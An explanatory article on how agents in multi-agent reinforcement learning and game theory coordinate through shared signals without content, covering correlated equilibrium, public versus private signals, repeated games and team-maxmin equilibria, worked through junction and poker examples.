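# Correlated signalling in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how shared signals without content acquire meaning

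## What a shared signal without content is

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, correlated signalling is when learning programs coordinate using a signal that they all observe but that is unrelated to their task. The smallest example is two cars, A and B, that arrive at a junction at the same moment from different roads. Each can go or stop. If both go, they crash, and if both stop, neither gets through. The aim is for exactly one car to go at each meeting, and for each car to go half the time over many meetings. The cars cannot communicate with each other.

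Suppose each car draws its action independently, as if its driver tossed a private coin. Let p be the probability that A goes and q the probability that B goes. Then A goes while B stops with probability p(1 − q), and B goes while A stops with probability (1 − p)q. Both products should equal 1/2. The first can reach 1/2 only if p is at least 1/2 and q is at most 1/2, and the second only if p is at most 1/2 and q is at least 1/2. Both conditions hold only when p = q = 1/2, but then each product is 1/4, so no pair of probabilities works. With fair coins, one car goes while the other stops in half of their meetings, they crash in a quarter, and both stop in the remaining quarter. *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses this example and gives the equation for the related case in which two agents have to pick the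 same action.

Now put up a lamp that both drivers can see. It shows blue or white, each half the time, and a random number generator with no connection to the traffic picks the colour. Let A go on blue and stop on white, and let B do the reverse. Each car still decides alone. Someone who recorded only the cars, and never looked at the lamp, would see A go and B stop in half of the meetings, B go and A stop in the other half, and no crashes at all. In symbols, with z for the colour and π for each car's rule, the probability that A does a while B does b is

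P(a, b) = Σ P(z) · π_A(a | z) · π_B(b | z), summed over the colours z.

For any one colour the cars' probabilities multiply, exactly as before. Averaged over the colours they no longer have to.

Nothing about blue made it A's colour. A rule for one car assigns "go" or "stop" to each colour, so each car has four possible rules and the pair has sixteen combinations. Only four of them avoid both crashes and standstills:

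| A goes | B goes | Who gets through |
|---|---|---|
| always | never | A, every time |
| never | always | B, every time |
| on blue | on white | each half the time |
| on white | on blue | each half the time |

Two of these combinations ignore the lamp, yet they avoid crashes and standstills as well as the others do. Similarly, agents sharing a common resource can avoid all taking from it at once without a signal, if one agent always takes and another never does. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) write in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* that agents with uncorrelated policies cannot rule out everyone taking at once, but this is true only if every agent sometimes takes. The lamp matters when fixed roles are unsuitable, for instance because B's owner objects to waiting every time, or because an opponent could exploit a team that always does the same thing.

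### Agents, rewards and policies

In the research literature, the cars are *agents*. An agent is a program that observes something, chooses an action and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well things went. At the junction, the reward might be 1 when exactly one car goes and 0 otherwise. An agent chooses using its *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action for each possible observation. The goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

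The agent learns by trial and error, without being told which action is right. It starts with a policy that is close to random and acts many times, while a learning algorithm raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than usual and lowers the probability of the rest. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and the algorithm changes the network's weights. To add a shared signal, Danassis and colleagues give each agent one more input and leave the learning algorithm, the rewards and the basic design of the network unchanged.

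The multi-agent case is hard because the other agents are learning too. Whether A benefits from going on blue depends on how B currently responds to blue, and B's response is just as unsettled as A's. An action that earned a reward earlier may later cause a crash, even though the road hasn't changed.

When the cars at the junction toss private coins, they use *independent randomisation*. Each agent draws its action from its own policy, so joint probabilities are products of individual ones. A single controller that picks both cars' actions could instead toss one coin for the pair. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) sorts multi-agent methods into three families. The first is this kind of *fully centralised* control, which assumes something like fast, free and perfect communication during play. In the second, fully decentralised methods, agents both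 learn and act on their own information. The third and most common is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. The algorithm may use all agents' observations and actions during training, which typically takes place in a simulator, but each agent has only its own during play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a design principle rather than one algorithm. In a typical version, a second network, called the critic, receives all agents' information and estimates how good a joint action was. These estimates help to adjust the policies, and the critic is no longer used once training ends.

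In centralised training, a trainer with full information can steer the cars towards "A always goes", but p and q still multiply at the moment of play, so the cars cannot reach half-and-half. This restriction applies to draws made on the same observations, which is why Chen and colleagues formulate it separately for each state of the game. Anything that varies and that both agents can see can loosen it. For example, two cars that meet daily and both remember who went last time could take turns without a lamp. The shared signal is the simplest common observation of this kind, because it contains no useful information about the task.

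### What the signal lacks

An *exogenous signal* is a value that agents observe but that comes from outside the game, has no effect on rewards and carries no information about the state of the task (the facts about the environment that determine what an action will lead to). It also has no sender, meaning that nobody chooses its value to communicate something. Ordinary examples tend to fail some part of this definition. A modern traffic light with sensors in the road gives longer green phases to the busier street, so its colour is evidence about traffic. A driver who runs a red light may get a fine, so the colour also affects rewards. The colour of the lamp at the imaginary junction carries no information about traffic and has no effect on rewards.

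Economists drew the same distinction earlier. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, call a variable intrinsic if it affects an economy's fundamentals (people's preferences, their endowments and what they can produce) and extrinsic if it does not. They use "sunspots" as shorthand for extrinsic randomness, but note that real sunspots might well affect harvests, which would make them intrinsic.

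Danassis and colleagues suggest the date or time as signals that are freely available to everybody. In a real fishery, which their simulation imitates, the date could easily be informative about the fish stock. But the signal they give their agents is a repeating sequence of arbitrary integers, which does meet the definition of a shared signal without content.

A repeating sequence is not random, whereas Chen and colleagues draw a new random signal at the start of each round. The difference has less effect than it may seem on whether agents can coordinate using the signal. Shell (2007), in *Sunspot Equilibrium*, makes a similar point about economies, roughly that if people's expectations can depend on sunspots, they can equally well depend on the date, and vice versa. A periodic signal is predictable, however, to anyone who knows its period.

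Shell describes a general definition of extrinsic uncertainty, due to the economist Yves Balasko, that also gives a test for whether a signal is empty. If two random events swap names, along with their probabilities and what people do in each, nobody should be better or worse off. At the junction, this means exchanging blue and white in the lamp and in both cars' rules. Every reward stays the same. If any reward changed, the colour would matter in its own right.

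### Meaning as joint behaviour

A signal that carries no information can still have meaning in a restricted sense: its meaning is the joint behaviour that the agents have learned to produce when they observe it. Blue means nothing before training, because the cars act the same way whatever the colour, but afterwards it might mean "A goes, B stops". It may also never acquire a meaning, because if B ignores the lamp, A gains nothing by attending to it, and vice versa. Chen and colleagues name this as a practical problem with their own proposal, since agents can treat a signal without information as noise and learn to disregard it.

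Researchers often check whether a signal has acquired meaning by computing its *mutual information* with the agents' actions, which measures how much knowing the signal reduces uncertainty about what the agents do. When the cars ignore the lamp, the mutual information is zero. Under "A on blue, B on white", it is one bit, because the colour determines which of two equally likely outcomes occurs. But high mutual information does not show that the agents are coordinating well. If A goes only on blue and B always goes, the mutual information is still one bit, because the colour still determines what both cars do, even though they crash whenever the lamp is blue. A *convention* is a settled pattern in which each agent's action depends on the signal and no agent would gain if it alone departed from the pattern. The crashing pattern is not a convention, because A would gain by never going.

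Agents can respond to a shared signal with the same action or with different ones. Coordination games come in two basic sorts, which *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on David Lewis's theory of convention, calls correlative and complementary. In a correlative game the players do well by matching. For example, two friends who want to have dinner together and let a coin pick the restaurant give the same response to heads. In a complementary game the players do well by differing, as with the cars at the junction, which have to give opposite responses to blue.

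For agents to respond in opposite ways to the same signal, they must differ in some way that the signal does not supply. If both cars run the same policy on identical inputs, each goes on blue with the same probability p, so the chance that exactly one goes is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. The same limit applies on white, and more colours would not raise it, because both cars would still see the same colour. Separate networks can learn different roles because they start from different random weights. Chen and colleagues train their agents this way, without shared parameters. Another solution is to give each agent an input that identifies it, such as the road it is on. Matching responses do not require the agents to differ, so every agent can use a copy of the same policy.

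### Signals that somebody sends

In philosophy and in much work on artificial agents, "signalling" refers to a different situation, which Lewis analysed in 1969. A sender knows something that a receiver needs to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells Lewis's example. A sexton can see whether the British soldiers are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea, and hangs no lantern, one lantern or two in the belfry. Paul Revere can see the lanterns but not the soldiers, and acts accordingly. The meaning of each number of lanterns is arbitrary, like that of the colours at the junction, and the two men must settle on the same code.

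Unlike the lamp, the lanterns give Revere a fact he lacks. The drivers could see everything on the road and still not know which of them should go, because that depends on what the other will do. A lantern signal can therefore be false, for example if the sexton hangs two when the soldiers are coming by land, but a blue lamp cannot be true or false of anything. A driver who does not act on the lamp as the other expects has broken the convention, not made an error about the world.

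Even when a signal has a sender, agents can coordinate successfully without sharing a code. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a version of Lewis's game in which the sender never sees the receiver's action and both are told only the reward. The agents always reached the best possible reward, but in some runs the receiver took an action that the sender would not have chosen on getting the same signal. A pair can manage this by using a word one way when the first agent sends it and another way when the second does. Agents with such mismatched readings then failed to coordinate with new partners. The mismatch disappeared when at least three agents learned together and every agent could interact with every other. When the signal is exogenous, different responses don't indicate misunderstanding, since the convention at the junction requires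 the cars to respond differently. But newcomers can still cause failures, as when a third car that has learned "go on blue" elsewhere crashes into A.

A further alternative is for agents to send each other messages during play. A message can convey facts that a randomly coloured lamp can't, such as that A is an ambulance, but learning to communicate is harder. Chen and colleagues break communication into three tasks: an agent must send something meaningful, the right message must get through (which is difficult when many agents use one channel at once), and the recipient must interpret it correctly. An exogenous signal leaves agents only the task of interpretation. It also needs no channel between them, which is useful in a fishery or on a road where the participants are strangers.

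The idea goes back to Aumann (1974), *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. Forges and Ray (2024) recount in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* that Aumann let players base their actions on events outside the game, which gave rise to the concept of correlated equilibrium. Economists developed a related idea, sunspots, which are random events that can move a market only because people expect them to. Evidence on when agents form conventions around such signals comes from mathematical proofs, laboratory games with human players, and training experiments with neural networks, the main ones dating from 2019 to 2021.

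## What a public signal can do for self-interested agents

In the lamp example, both cars wanted exactly one of them to go. Suppose instead that each car has its own reward, and that a car can yield by slowing down, so that two cars which both yield still get through after a short delay. The rewards, which game theorists call payoffs, are as follows, with A's listed first:

| | B yields | B goes |
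|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of Chicken, with the payoffs that Aumann (1987) uses in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. The two cars get the highest total payoff, 12, if both yield. But a car that expects the other to yield would rather go and get 7 than yield and get 6.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which players make any random choices independently and none can gain by changing only its own policy. Chicken has three. In two of them, one car always goes and the other always yields, for a total payoff of 9. In the third, both cars randomise. If B yields with probability q, A expects 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q from yielding and 7q from going. A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires q = 2/3, and the same holds for B. Each car then expects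 14/3, or about 4.67, for a total of 9.33, and they crash in one meeting out of nine.

### Correlation devices and correlated equilibrium

Aumann's players base their actions on outside events, which different players may observe differently. A *correlation device* is a random source that players observe, fully or in part, before they act. It consists of a set of possible outcomes, a probability for each outcome, and, for each player, a list of which outcomes that player can tell apart.

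Forges and Ray retell an example of Aumann's in which the device has three equally likely outcomes. At the junction, the device could be a lamp that shows blue, white or grey. A filter on A's windscreen lets the driver tell only whether the lamp is blue, and B's driver can tell only whether it is white. A goes on blue, B goes on white, and each yields otherwise. The two-colour lamp is a simpler device, a *public signal*, because both drivers see its colour.

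Since all that matters to a driver is what to do, any such device can be replaced by *private recommendations*. A mediator draws a joint action from a distribution p and tells each player only that player's part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player gains by departing after hearing the recommendation, provided that the others follow theirs. Write a_i for the action recommended to player i, b_i for any alternative, a_−i for the other players' actions and u_i for player i's payoff. The condition is

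Σ p(a_i, a_−i) · [u_i(a_i, a_−i) − u_i(b_i, a_−i)] ≥ 0, summed over a_−i,

for every player, every recommendation and every alternative. Aumann shows that this definition and the 1974 one, in which players may learn more than their own action, allow exactly the same distributions.

Correlating the players' actions is not enough to satisfy the condition. In a prisoner's dilemma from the same paper, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If a coin toss decided who defects, each would average 3. But the player whose turn it was to cooperate would get 1 instead of 0 by defecting, so a self-interested player would not follow the coin.

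In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which Forges and Ray trace to work by Moulin and Vial in 1978, players have to decide before they hear anything. Each can accept the recommendation, whatever it turns out to be, or commit to one fixed action. Nobody should gain by committing:

Σ p(a) · [u_i(a) − u_i(b_i, a_−i)] ≥ 0, summed over all joint actions a.

In rock-paper-scissors, a distribution of play can be a coarse correlated equilibrium without being a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator recommends the same move to both players, each move a third of the time, so that they always draw. A player who commits to rock in advance wins, loses and draws equally often and so gains nothing, as the coarse condition requires. But a player who has just heard "rock" knows that the opponent heard it too and can win with paper, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. When every player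 has only two actions, as in Chicken, the two conditions coincide. The coarse version matters mostly because many learning rules guarantee nothing stronger.

Aumann's 1987 paper also gives a reason to expect correlated equilibria where nobody has installed a device. If all players maximise their expected payoff given what they know, if this is common knowledge, and if they all started from the same probabilities, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. Most of the controversy is about the shared starting probabilities. Aumann shows that without them, two players can both expect to win 3 in a zero-sum game. The theorem doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium the players will end up in.

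### How private recommendations raise the total

With the three-colour lamp, both cars yield in a third of their meetings, only A goes in another third, and only B goes in the rest. A driver who should go knows that the other will yield, so going earns 7 and yielding earns 6. A driver who should yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, and so expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from going. Both drivers therefore follow the lamp. Each averages 5, and their total of 10 is higher than in any Nash equilibrium.

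Average payoffs are higher still if the lamp is grey half the time, and blue and white a quarter of the time each. A driver who should yield now expects the other to yield with probability 2/3. Yielding gives 2/3 · 6 + 1/3 · 2 = 14/3, and going gives 2/3 · 7 = 14/3. The payoffs are equal, so the driver gains nothing by disobeying. Each car averages 5.25, for a total of 10.5.

No correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher total. Let g be the probability that both cars yield. When A obeys a recommendation to yield, it gives up 1 if B yields and gains 2 if B goes, so A will obey only if twice the probability of "A yields, B goes" is at least g. The same is true of B with the roles exchanged. Adding the two conditions shows that the probability that exactly one car goes is at least g, so g is at most 1/2. The total is then at most 12 · 1/2 + 9 · 1/2 = 10.5.

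### What happens when both see the whole draw

Without the filters on the windscreens, each driver knows when the signal is grey that the other is supposed to yield, so each would rather go. If both go, they crash. With the filters on, the recommendation to yield worked only because a driver who received it could not tell whether the other car was about to go.

The same argument applies to any public signal in a game that the players play once. Given any one value z, the players act independently, as they did for each colour of the lamp. Any player who could gain by acting differently at that value would do so. The players must therefore play a Nash equilibrium at each value, and their behaviour over all values is a mixture of Nash equilibria. Conversely, a public signal can produce any such mixture if it takes enough values with suitable probabilities. Blume (2025) writes in *Correlation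 through Language Games* that the corresponding limit for players who talk openly before a game is well known.

In this version of Chicken, the three Nash equilibria have total payoffs of 9, 9 and 9.33, so no mixture of them exceeds 9.33, which the cars can reach without a public signal by tossing private coins. A public lamp that gives each car the road half the time is fair and prevents crashes, but it yields an average of 4.5 each. Both cars would average more in the mixed equilibrium, even with its occasional crash.

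*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) blurs this distinction. It works through the same game with the same distribution and gets 10.5. That figure is correct because, in both the formal definition and the example, the mediator privately tells each agent its own action. But the example then describes the mediator as "a shared random seed broadcast to both policies before they act". Elsewhere, the monograph explains how to build this by drawing an integer from a seed that every policy can read, looking up a joint action in a table, and giving each agent only its own part.

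Whether that works depends on what the agents receive. If a separate program does the lookup and gives each agent only its own part, the parts are private recommendations and the agents can reach a total of 10.5. If both policies receive the integer itself, it is a public signal. Each agent can then learn at which integers the other yields, and gains by going at those. Garrido-Merchán credits a shared seed with closing 1.17 of the 2.67 points between the mixed equilibrium and the total of 12. For self-interested agents that see the seed and meet once, the correct figure is zero. Garrido-Merchán also calls the public random signal used in the theory of repeated games "the same object" as the device behind correlated equilibrium, which is true only if that device is public.

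A designer who controls the software in both cars can enforce the separation. Two owners who can each read the seed would need some other way to keep the recommendations private. Blume reviews several from earlier work. For example, four or more players can hold private conversations within subgroups, and two players can exchange physical urns or rely on limits on each other's computing power.

Blume's own method needs only messages that everyone hears, as long as people sometimes fail to understand them. A physician and a lawyer play Chicken with slightly different payoffs. Each first sends one of two messages at random in professional jargon, and the two messages together act as a coin toss that decides who goes and who yields. Each player has a one-in-three chance of not understanding the other's jargon, and only that player knows whether they understood. A player who does not understand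 yields. Each player's average payoff is then 11/3 (about 3.67), compared with 3.5 if both always understood.

The same construction works with the two-colour lamp and the original payoffs. Suppose each driver independently misses the lamp in one meeting out of three, without the other noticing, and yields whenever this happens.

- A driver who sees that it is their turn goes, because the other is certain to yield.
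- A driver who sees that it is the other's turn expects 3.33 from yielding and 2.33 from going.
- A driver who missed the lamp expects 4.67 either way, so yielding is as good as going.

When the cars sometimes miss the lamp, both yield in a third of meetings and each goes alone in a third, as with the three-colour lamp. Each car therefore averages 5, which is more than it gets with a lamp that both always see.

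### Where a public signal is enough

Whether turn-taking does better than independent randomisation depends on the payoffs. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, chose a version of Chicken in which a public and a private device give the same expected payoff, and no correlated equilibrium gives a higher one. The table compares their game with Blume's and with the original. The first column lists the payoffs for yielding when the other player yields, yielding when the other goes, going when the other yields, and going when the other goes.

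| Payoffs | Mixed equilibrium | Turn-taking with a public signal | Best private recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 7, 0 (Aumann) | 4.67 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| 4, 2, 5, 0 (Blume) | 3.33 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| 14, 11, 17, 2 (Bone and colleagues) | 13.25 | 14 | 14 |

Private recommendations raise the total payoff above that of turn-taking only if two cars earn more together when both yield than when one goes and the other yields. In the game that Bone and colleagues use, the total is 28 in both cases, so ruling out the case where both yield doesn't reduce the payoff. At the original junction, where two stopped cars earned nothing, a public lamp achieves the best possible result.

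Public signals are especially useful when players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Suppose the two friends who let a coin pick the restaurant each get 2 from eating together at their own favourite, 1 from eating together at the other's, and nothing from eating apart. In the mixed equilibrium they go to different places five times out of nine and average 0.67 each. With the coin they average 1.5 each. Always going to the same friend's favourite is also a Nash equilibrium, but then the other friend gets only 1 every time.

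The timing of the signal can matter too. Forges and Ray describe a game, due to Roger Myerson, in which player 1 first decides whether to go in or stay out. Staying out gives both players 3. If player 1 goes in, one player gets 7 and the other 2 if they coordinate, and both get nothing if they don't. If a public coin toss after entry decides who gets the 7, player 1 expects 4.5 from going in and does so. If player 1 knew the result beforehand, going in would be worthwhile only when player 1 was due the 7, and player 2 would never get more than 3. Private recommendations given before the start have the same problem, so they cannot achieve what a public signal after entry can.

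### What changes when the players meet again

The limit to mixtures of Nash equilibria applies when the cars meet only once. If they meet repeatedly and remember what happened, one driver can punish the other later for going out of turn. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight of the next meeting's payoff relative to the present one's, and measure payoffs as weighted averages per meeting. Suppose both cars yield every time, but if one ever goes, they play the mixed equilibrium from then on. Yielding gives 6 and going once gives 7(1 − δ) + 4.67δ, so yielding is at least as good when δ is 3/7 or more. If the threat is harsher, and the other car will always go after a violation, going once gives only 7(1 − δ) + 2δ, and δ need only be 1/5 or more. Both threats are credible because each is to play a Nash equilibrium of the single game at every later meeting.

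The cars reach a total of 12 without a lamp, which is more than private recommendations can give in one meeting. They can also now follow a public lamp that sometimes tells both of them to yield. With the lamp that is grey half the time and no filters, a driver who goes on grey gains 1 immediately, but under the harsher threat its average payoff drops from 5.25 to 2 in all later meetings. Obeying is worthwhile if 1 − δ is at most 3.25δ, which means δ must be at least 4/17, or about 0.24.

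In the lecture notes *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Manea, 2016), the public signal is a new random number between 0 and 1, drawn before each meeting. Its main use is to average payoffs. If the players can sustain two pairs of payoffs, they can sustain any weighted average of them by letting the signal choose between the two at the start. Manea also presents the folk theorem that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986. Under this theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any pair of average payoffs that some mixture of outcomes can produce, provided both get more than their *minmax* payoff, the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In Chicken the minmax payoff is 2, so the sustainable pairs range from 6 each down to barely more than 2 each. The theorem allows a very wide range of outcomes but does not help predict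 which one will occur.

Patient players do not strictly need the random signal. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, prove that a fixed sequence of actions can give exactly the same average payoffs. At each date, the basic procedure selects the outcome that has fallen furthest behind its intended share, with later dates counting for less. In their 1986 paper, they had said that payoffs could be matched only approximately without a public signal. Garrido-Merchán repeats this qualification, but the 1991 result makes it unnecessary.

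For less patient players, the signal can equalise expected payoffs when fixed turn-taking cannot. If A goes first and the cars then strictly alternate, A averages 4.63 and B 4.37 when δ is 0.9, because A's first turn comes sooner. At δ = 1/2, the cars could equalise their payoffs by letting A go at the first meeting and B at every later one. Below 1/2, the first meeting counts for more than all later ones together, so no fixed schedule that always lets exactly one car go can give them equal payoffs. Tossing a fair coin before each meeting to decide who goes gives both 4.5 in expectation, however impatient they are.

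Private information can still help when players meet repeatedly. Prokopovych and Smith (2004) show that equilibria in which players also condition their actions on private information can support payoffs that public randomisation cannot. The clearest case in Chicken is when δ is zero, so the threat of future punishment has no effect. Private recommendations can give each car 5.25, while a public signal cannot raise the cars' average above 4.67.

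All the punishments above require agents that observe and remember each other's actions. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a policy without memory can sustain only the equilibria of the single game, however long play continues. For example, if two learning agents' only input is the colour of a public lamp, neither can respond to what the other did in the previous round. If they are self-interested and neither can gain by changing its policy, they again play a mixture of Nash equilibria.

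## Why a team facing an opponent needs a shared signal

In Chicken, a public lamp could not get both cars to yield, because a driver who knew the other would yield preferred to go. This temptation disappears if all the players receive the same reward, because whatever benefits one benefits the rest. But such a team may not need a signal at all. If its environment doesn't react to its behavior, the expected reward from a mixture of joint actions is the average of their separate rewards. The best single joint action does at least as well, so the team can take it every time.

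This changes when the team faces an opponent that can learn its habits. The team then has to be unpredictable to the opponent while its members still coordinate their actions. Typical examples are two poker players who secretly share their winnings and the two defenders in bridge. Both pairs can agree on tactics beforehand but cannot talk during play.

### Matching a hidden choice

*Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Celli, Bongo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a small game. An opponent picks left or right. Two team members each pick a side too, without seeing the opponent's choice or each other's. If both match the opponent, the team wins K from the opponent. Otherwise the team gets nothing.

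Suppose the members randomise independently, going left with probabilities p and q. The team's expected payoff is Kpq if the opponent picks left and K(1 − p)(1 − q) if it picks right. An opponent that knows p and q will choose the side with the smaller value. The product of the two values is K² · p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most K²/16 because p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are each at most 1/4. The smaller value is therefore at most K/4. The members can reach K/4 by each flipping a private fair coin, but half the time they choose different sides and get nothing, whatever the opponent does.

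If both members instead look at the same fair coin, and go left on heads and right on tails, they always agree. They match the opponent half the time, so the team's guarantee doubles to K/2. No strategy can guarantee more, because the opponent can choose by tossing its own fair coin, and then no joint choice matches it more than half the time.

Only the team can be allowed to see its coin, because an opponent that saw it would always pick the other side and the team would get nothing. The signal also has to be unpredictable. A repeating sequence worked about as well as a random lamp at the junction, but an opponent that works out a sequence's period can predict every choice the team makes.

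### The best a team can guarantee

In longer games, the members choose between plans rather than single actions. A plan specifies one action for every situation that a member can distinguish, and a joint plan consists of one plan for each member. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, define the *team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation device*, or TMECor. (Later papers often write "coordination device".) It consists of a probability distribution x over joint plans and a strategy for the opponent, such that neither side gains by changing its own part. With two members, the team's part solves

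max over x, min over o, of Σ x(σ₁, σ₂) · u(σ₁, σ₂, o), summed over joint plans (σ₁, σ₂),

where o is the opponent's plan and u is the team's reward. Just before play, the device draws one joint plan from x, and the members carry it out.

A team can let every member see the whole draw, whereas the best device in Chicken had to hide part of it from each driver. At a TMECor, every joint plan the team uses earns the same reward against the opponent's strategy, and no other joint plan earns more, since the team would then gain by switching to it. A member who knows which plan was drawn therefore cannot raise the reward by departing from it, and neither can the whole team together. Celli and Gatti accordingly leave out the conditions that ensure self-interested players follow their recommendations. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) gives the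 same reason for treating a correlated team as a single player.

Members can also use a shared draw to carry out any other mixture of joint plans, as long as the draw takes enough values with suitable probabilities. If the mixture is a bad one, a member may have reason to depart from it, but doing so benefits the whole team.

The larger a team is, the more it can gain from correlation. In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) study games in which every player chooses once and the team's rewards are never negative. With n players, including the opponent, and m actions each, a shared draw can multiply the team's guarantee by at most m^(n−2). The matching game has three players with two actions each, so its doubling is the largest gain possible. If five team members must all match an opponent with four options, they win the prize one time in 1,024 by randomising independently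 and one time in four by using a shared draw.

### When one side pays less

Celli and colleagues also use an unequal version of the game, in which matching on the left pays K/2 and matching on the right still pays K. With K = 100, the prizes are 50 and 100. The opponent would rather lose 50 than 100, so the team has to go left more often than right.

Without a signal, the team's guarantee is the smaller of 50pq and 100(1 − p)(1 − q). For any given value of pq, the second expression is largest when p = q, so the members should use the same probability. The guarantee is then highest when 50p² = 100(1 − p)², which gives p = 2 − √2, or about 0.586, and a guarantee of about 17.2. Basilico and colleagues point out that the optimum without correlation can require irrational probabilities even with two teammates and three different payoffs, as it does here.

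With two equally likely signals, the members can go left on one and right on the other. Their expected payoff is then 25 if the opponent picks left and 50 if it picks right, so they can guarantee only 25. They do slightly better if they always go left on the first signal and each privately randomise on the second, going left with probability x. Both have to randomise, because if one always went right on the second signal, they would never both go left on it. Their expected payoff is then 25(1 + x²) if the opponent picks left and 50(1 − x)² if it picks right. These are equal when x = 2 − √3, or about 0.268, which guarantees about 26.8. Randomising on both signals would not improve on this.

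With three equally likely signals, the members can go left on two and right on the third. They then expect 50 · 2/3 = 33.3 if the opponent picks left and 100 · 1/3 = 33.3 if it picks right. This is the TMECor value, because no joint choice earns the team more than 33.3 against an opponent that goes left two thirds of the time.

More signals are not always better, however:

| Equally likely signals | Guarantee, fixed responses | Guarantee, with private mixing |
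|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 26.8 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 29.3 |
| 5 | 30 | 30.7 |
| 6 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Four signals are worse than three because four equal parts cannot be divided two to one. Celli and colleagues suggest that a reasonable number of signals should approximate the optimum well. That is true when the number is large, since the shortfall in this game is at most 33.3/N with N signals and fixed responses.

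The strategy with three signals also provides a way to construct one without any. In Basilico and colleagues' general method, one member keeps its overall probabilities from the correlated strategy, and every other member chooses uniformly among the actions it uses in that strategy. In the unequal game, one member goes left two thirds of the time and the other goes left half the time, which guarantees 16.7. This is exactly half of 33.3, the fraction their bound guarantees, and slightly below 17.2, the best possible without signals.

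### How many signals a team needs

Two signals are enough in this game if their probabilities can be unequal, with one occurring two thirds of the time. When every player chooses once, a team never needs more joint actions than the opponent has actions. Celli and Gatti prove a similar limit for sequential games, where a team needs no more joint plans than the opponent has sequences of moves. In *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies*, Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues (2021) therefore let a team learn how often each signal should occur.

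A team can do well with even fewer joint plans than these limits allow. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020), in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, calculated what two-member teams could achieve with only one, two or three joint plans, where one member of each plan could still randomise privately. In Goofspiel, a bidding card game, two plans were enough to reach the optimum. In one seating of Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game played here with 12 cards, the team's expected winnings were 0.0128 with one plan, 0.0367 with two and 0.0376 with three, compared with an optimum of 0.0380. In one version of Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game, expected winnings with three plans were 0.2466, compared with an optimum of 0.2765. That shortfall of about 11% is too large to fit the paper's description of two or three plans as near-optimal in all its games.

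### How hard the best strategy is to find

A shared draw makes the team's best strategy easier to compute as well as improving the outcome. If the game is given as a table of rewards for every combination of actions, linear programming finds a TMECor in time polynomial in the size of the table. In the unequal game, the problem is to make v as large as possible without exceeding 50x or 100(1 − x), where x is the probability that both members go left. Without a shared draw, the members' probabilities multiply, and finding the team's best strategy is NP-hard even from such a table, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two teams of two play each other without correlation, finding any Nash equilibrium is as hard as in games with no team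 structure.

In sequential games, this advantage mostly disappears because the table becomes too large. A member who can face ten different situations, with two actions in each, has 1,024 plans, and two such members have over a million joint plans. Celli and Gatti show that finding a TMECor is NP-hard with just two teammates. Even when the opponent's strategy is fixed and known, the team's best reply is hard to approximate closely. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022) found in *Team Belief DAG* that the problem is harder still when the opponent is also a team whose members know different things.

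Much of the difficulty comes from teammates having different information. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a team's options in a form whose size is at most proportional to H · (b + 1)^(k+1), where H is the number of positions in the game, b is the largest number of actions in any position, and k measures how much the teammates' information differs. The size grows exponentially only in k. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that a TMECor can be computed in polynomial time if teammates see the same things except each other's actions. But all these methods need an explicit description of the game, which is one reason to train agents by trial and error instead.

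### Can a signal replace a central controller?

In a state s, a central controller can assign any probabilities π_C(a | s) to the joint actions a, which agents that randomise independently cannot do. Chen and colleagues state as a general theorem that agents can reproduce every policy of the controller if they observe a common signal z.

In their proof, Chen and colleagues assign a separate signal value z to each joint action a, set P(z) = π_C(a | s), and have every agent perform its part of a when it sees z. This works if there is only one state. With several states, π_C(a | s) can change from state to state but P(z) cannot, because they also require the signal to carry no information that depends on the state.

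The junction example shows how the construction can fail. Suppose a controller lets exactly one car go at each meeting, and picks A half the time by day and three quarters of the time at night. The fair two-colour lamp can reproduce the daytime split. At night, each colour must still always send the same car to avoid crashes and standstills, so A can go in none, half or all of the meetings, but not three quarters. Changing the lamp's odds at night would solve the problem, and would tell the drivers nothing new if they can see that it is dark. But the lamp's distribution would then depend on the state.

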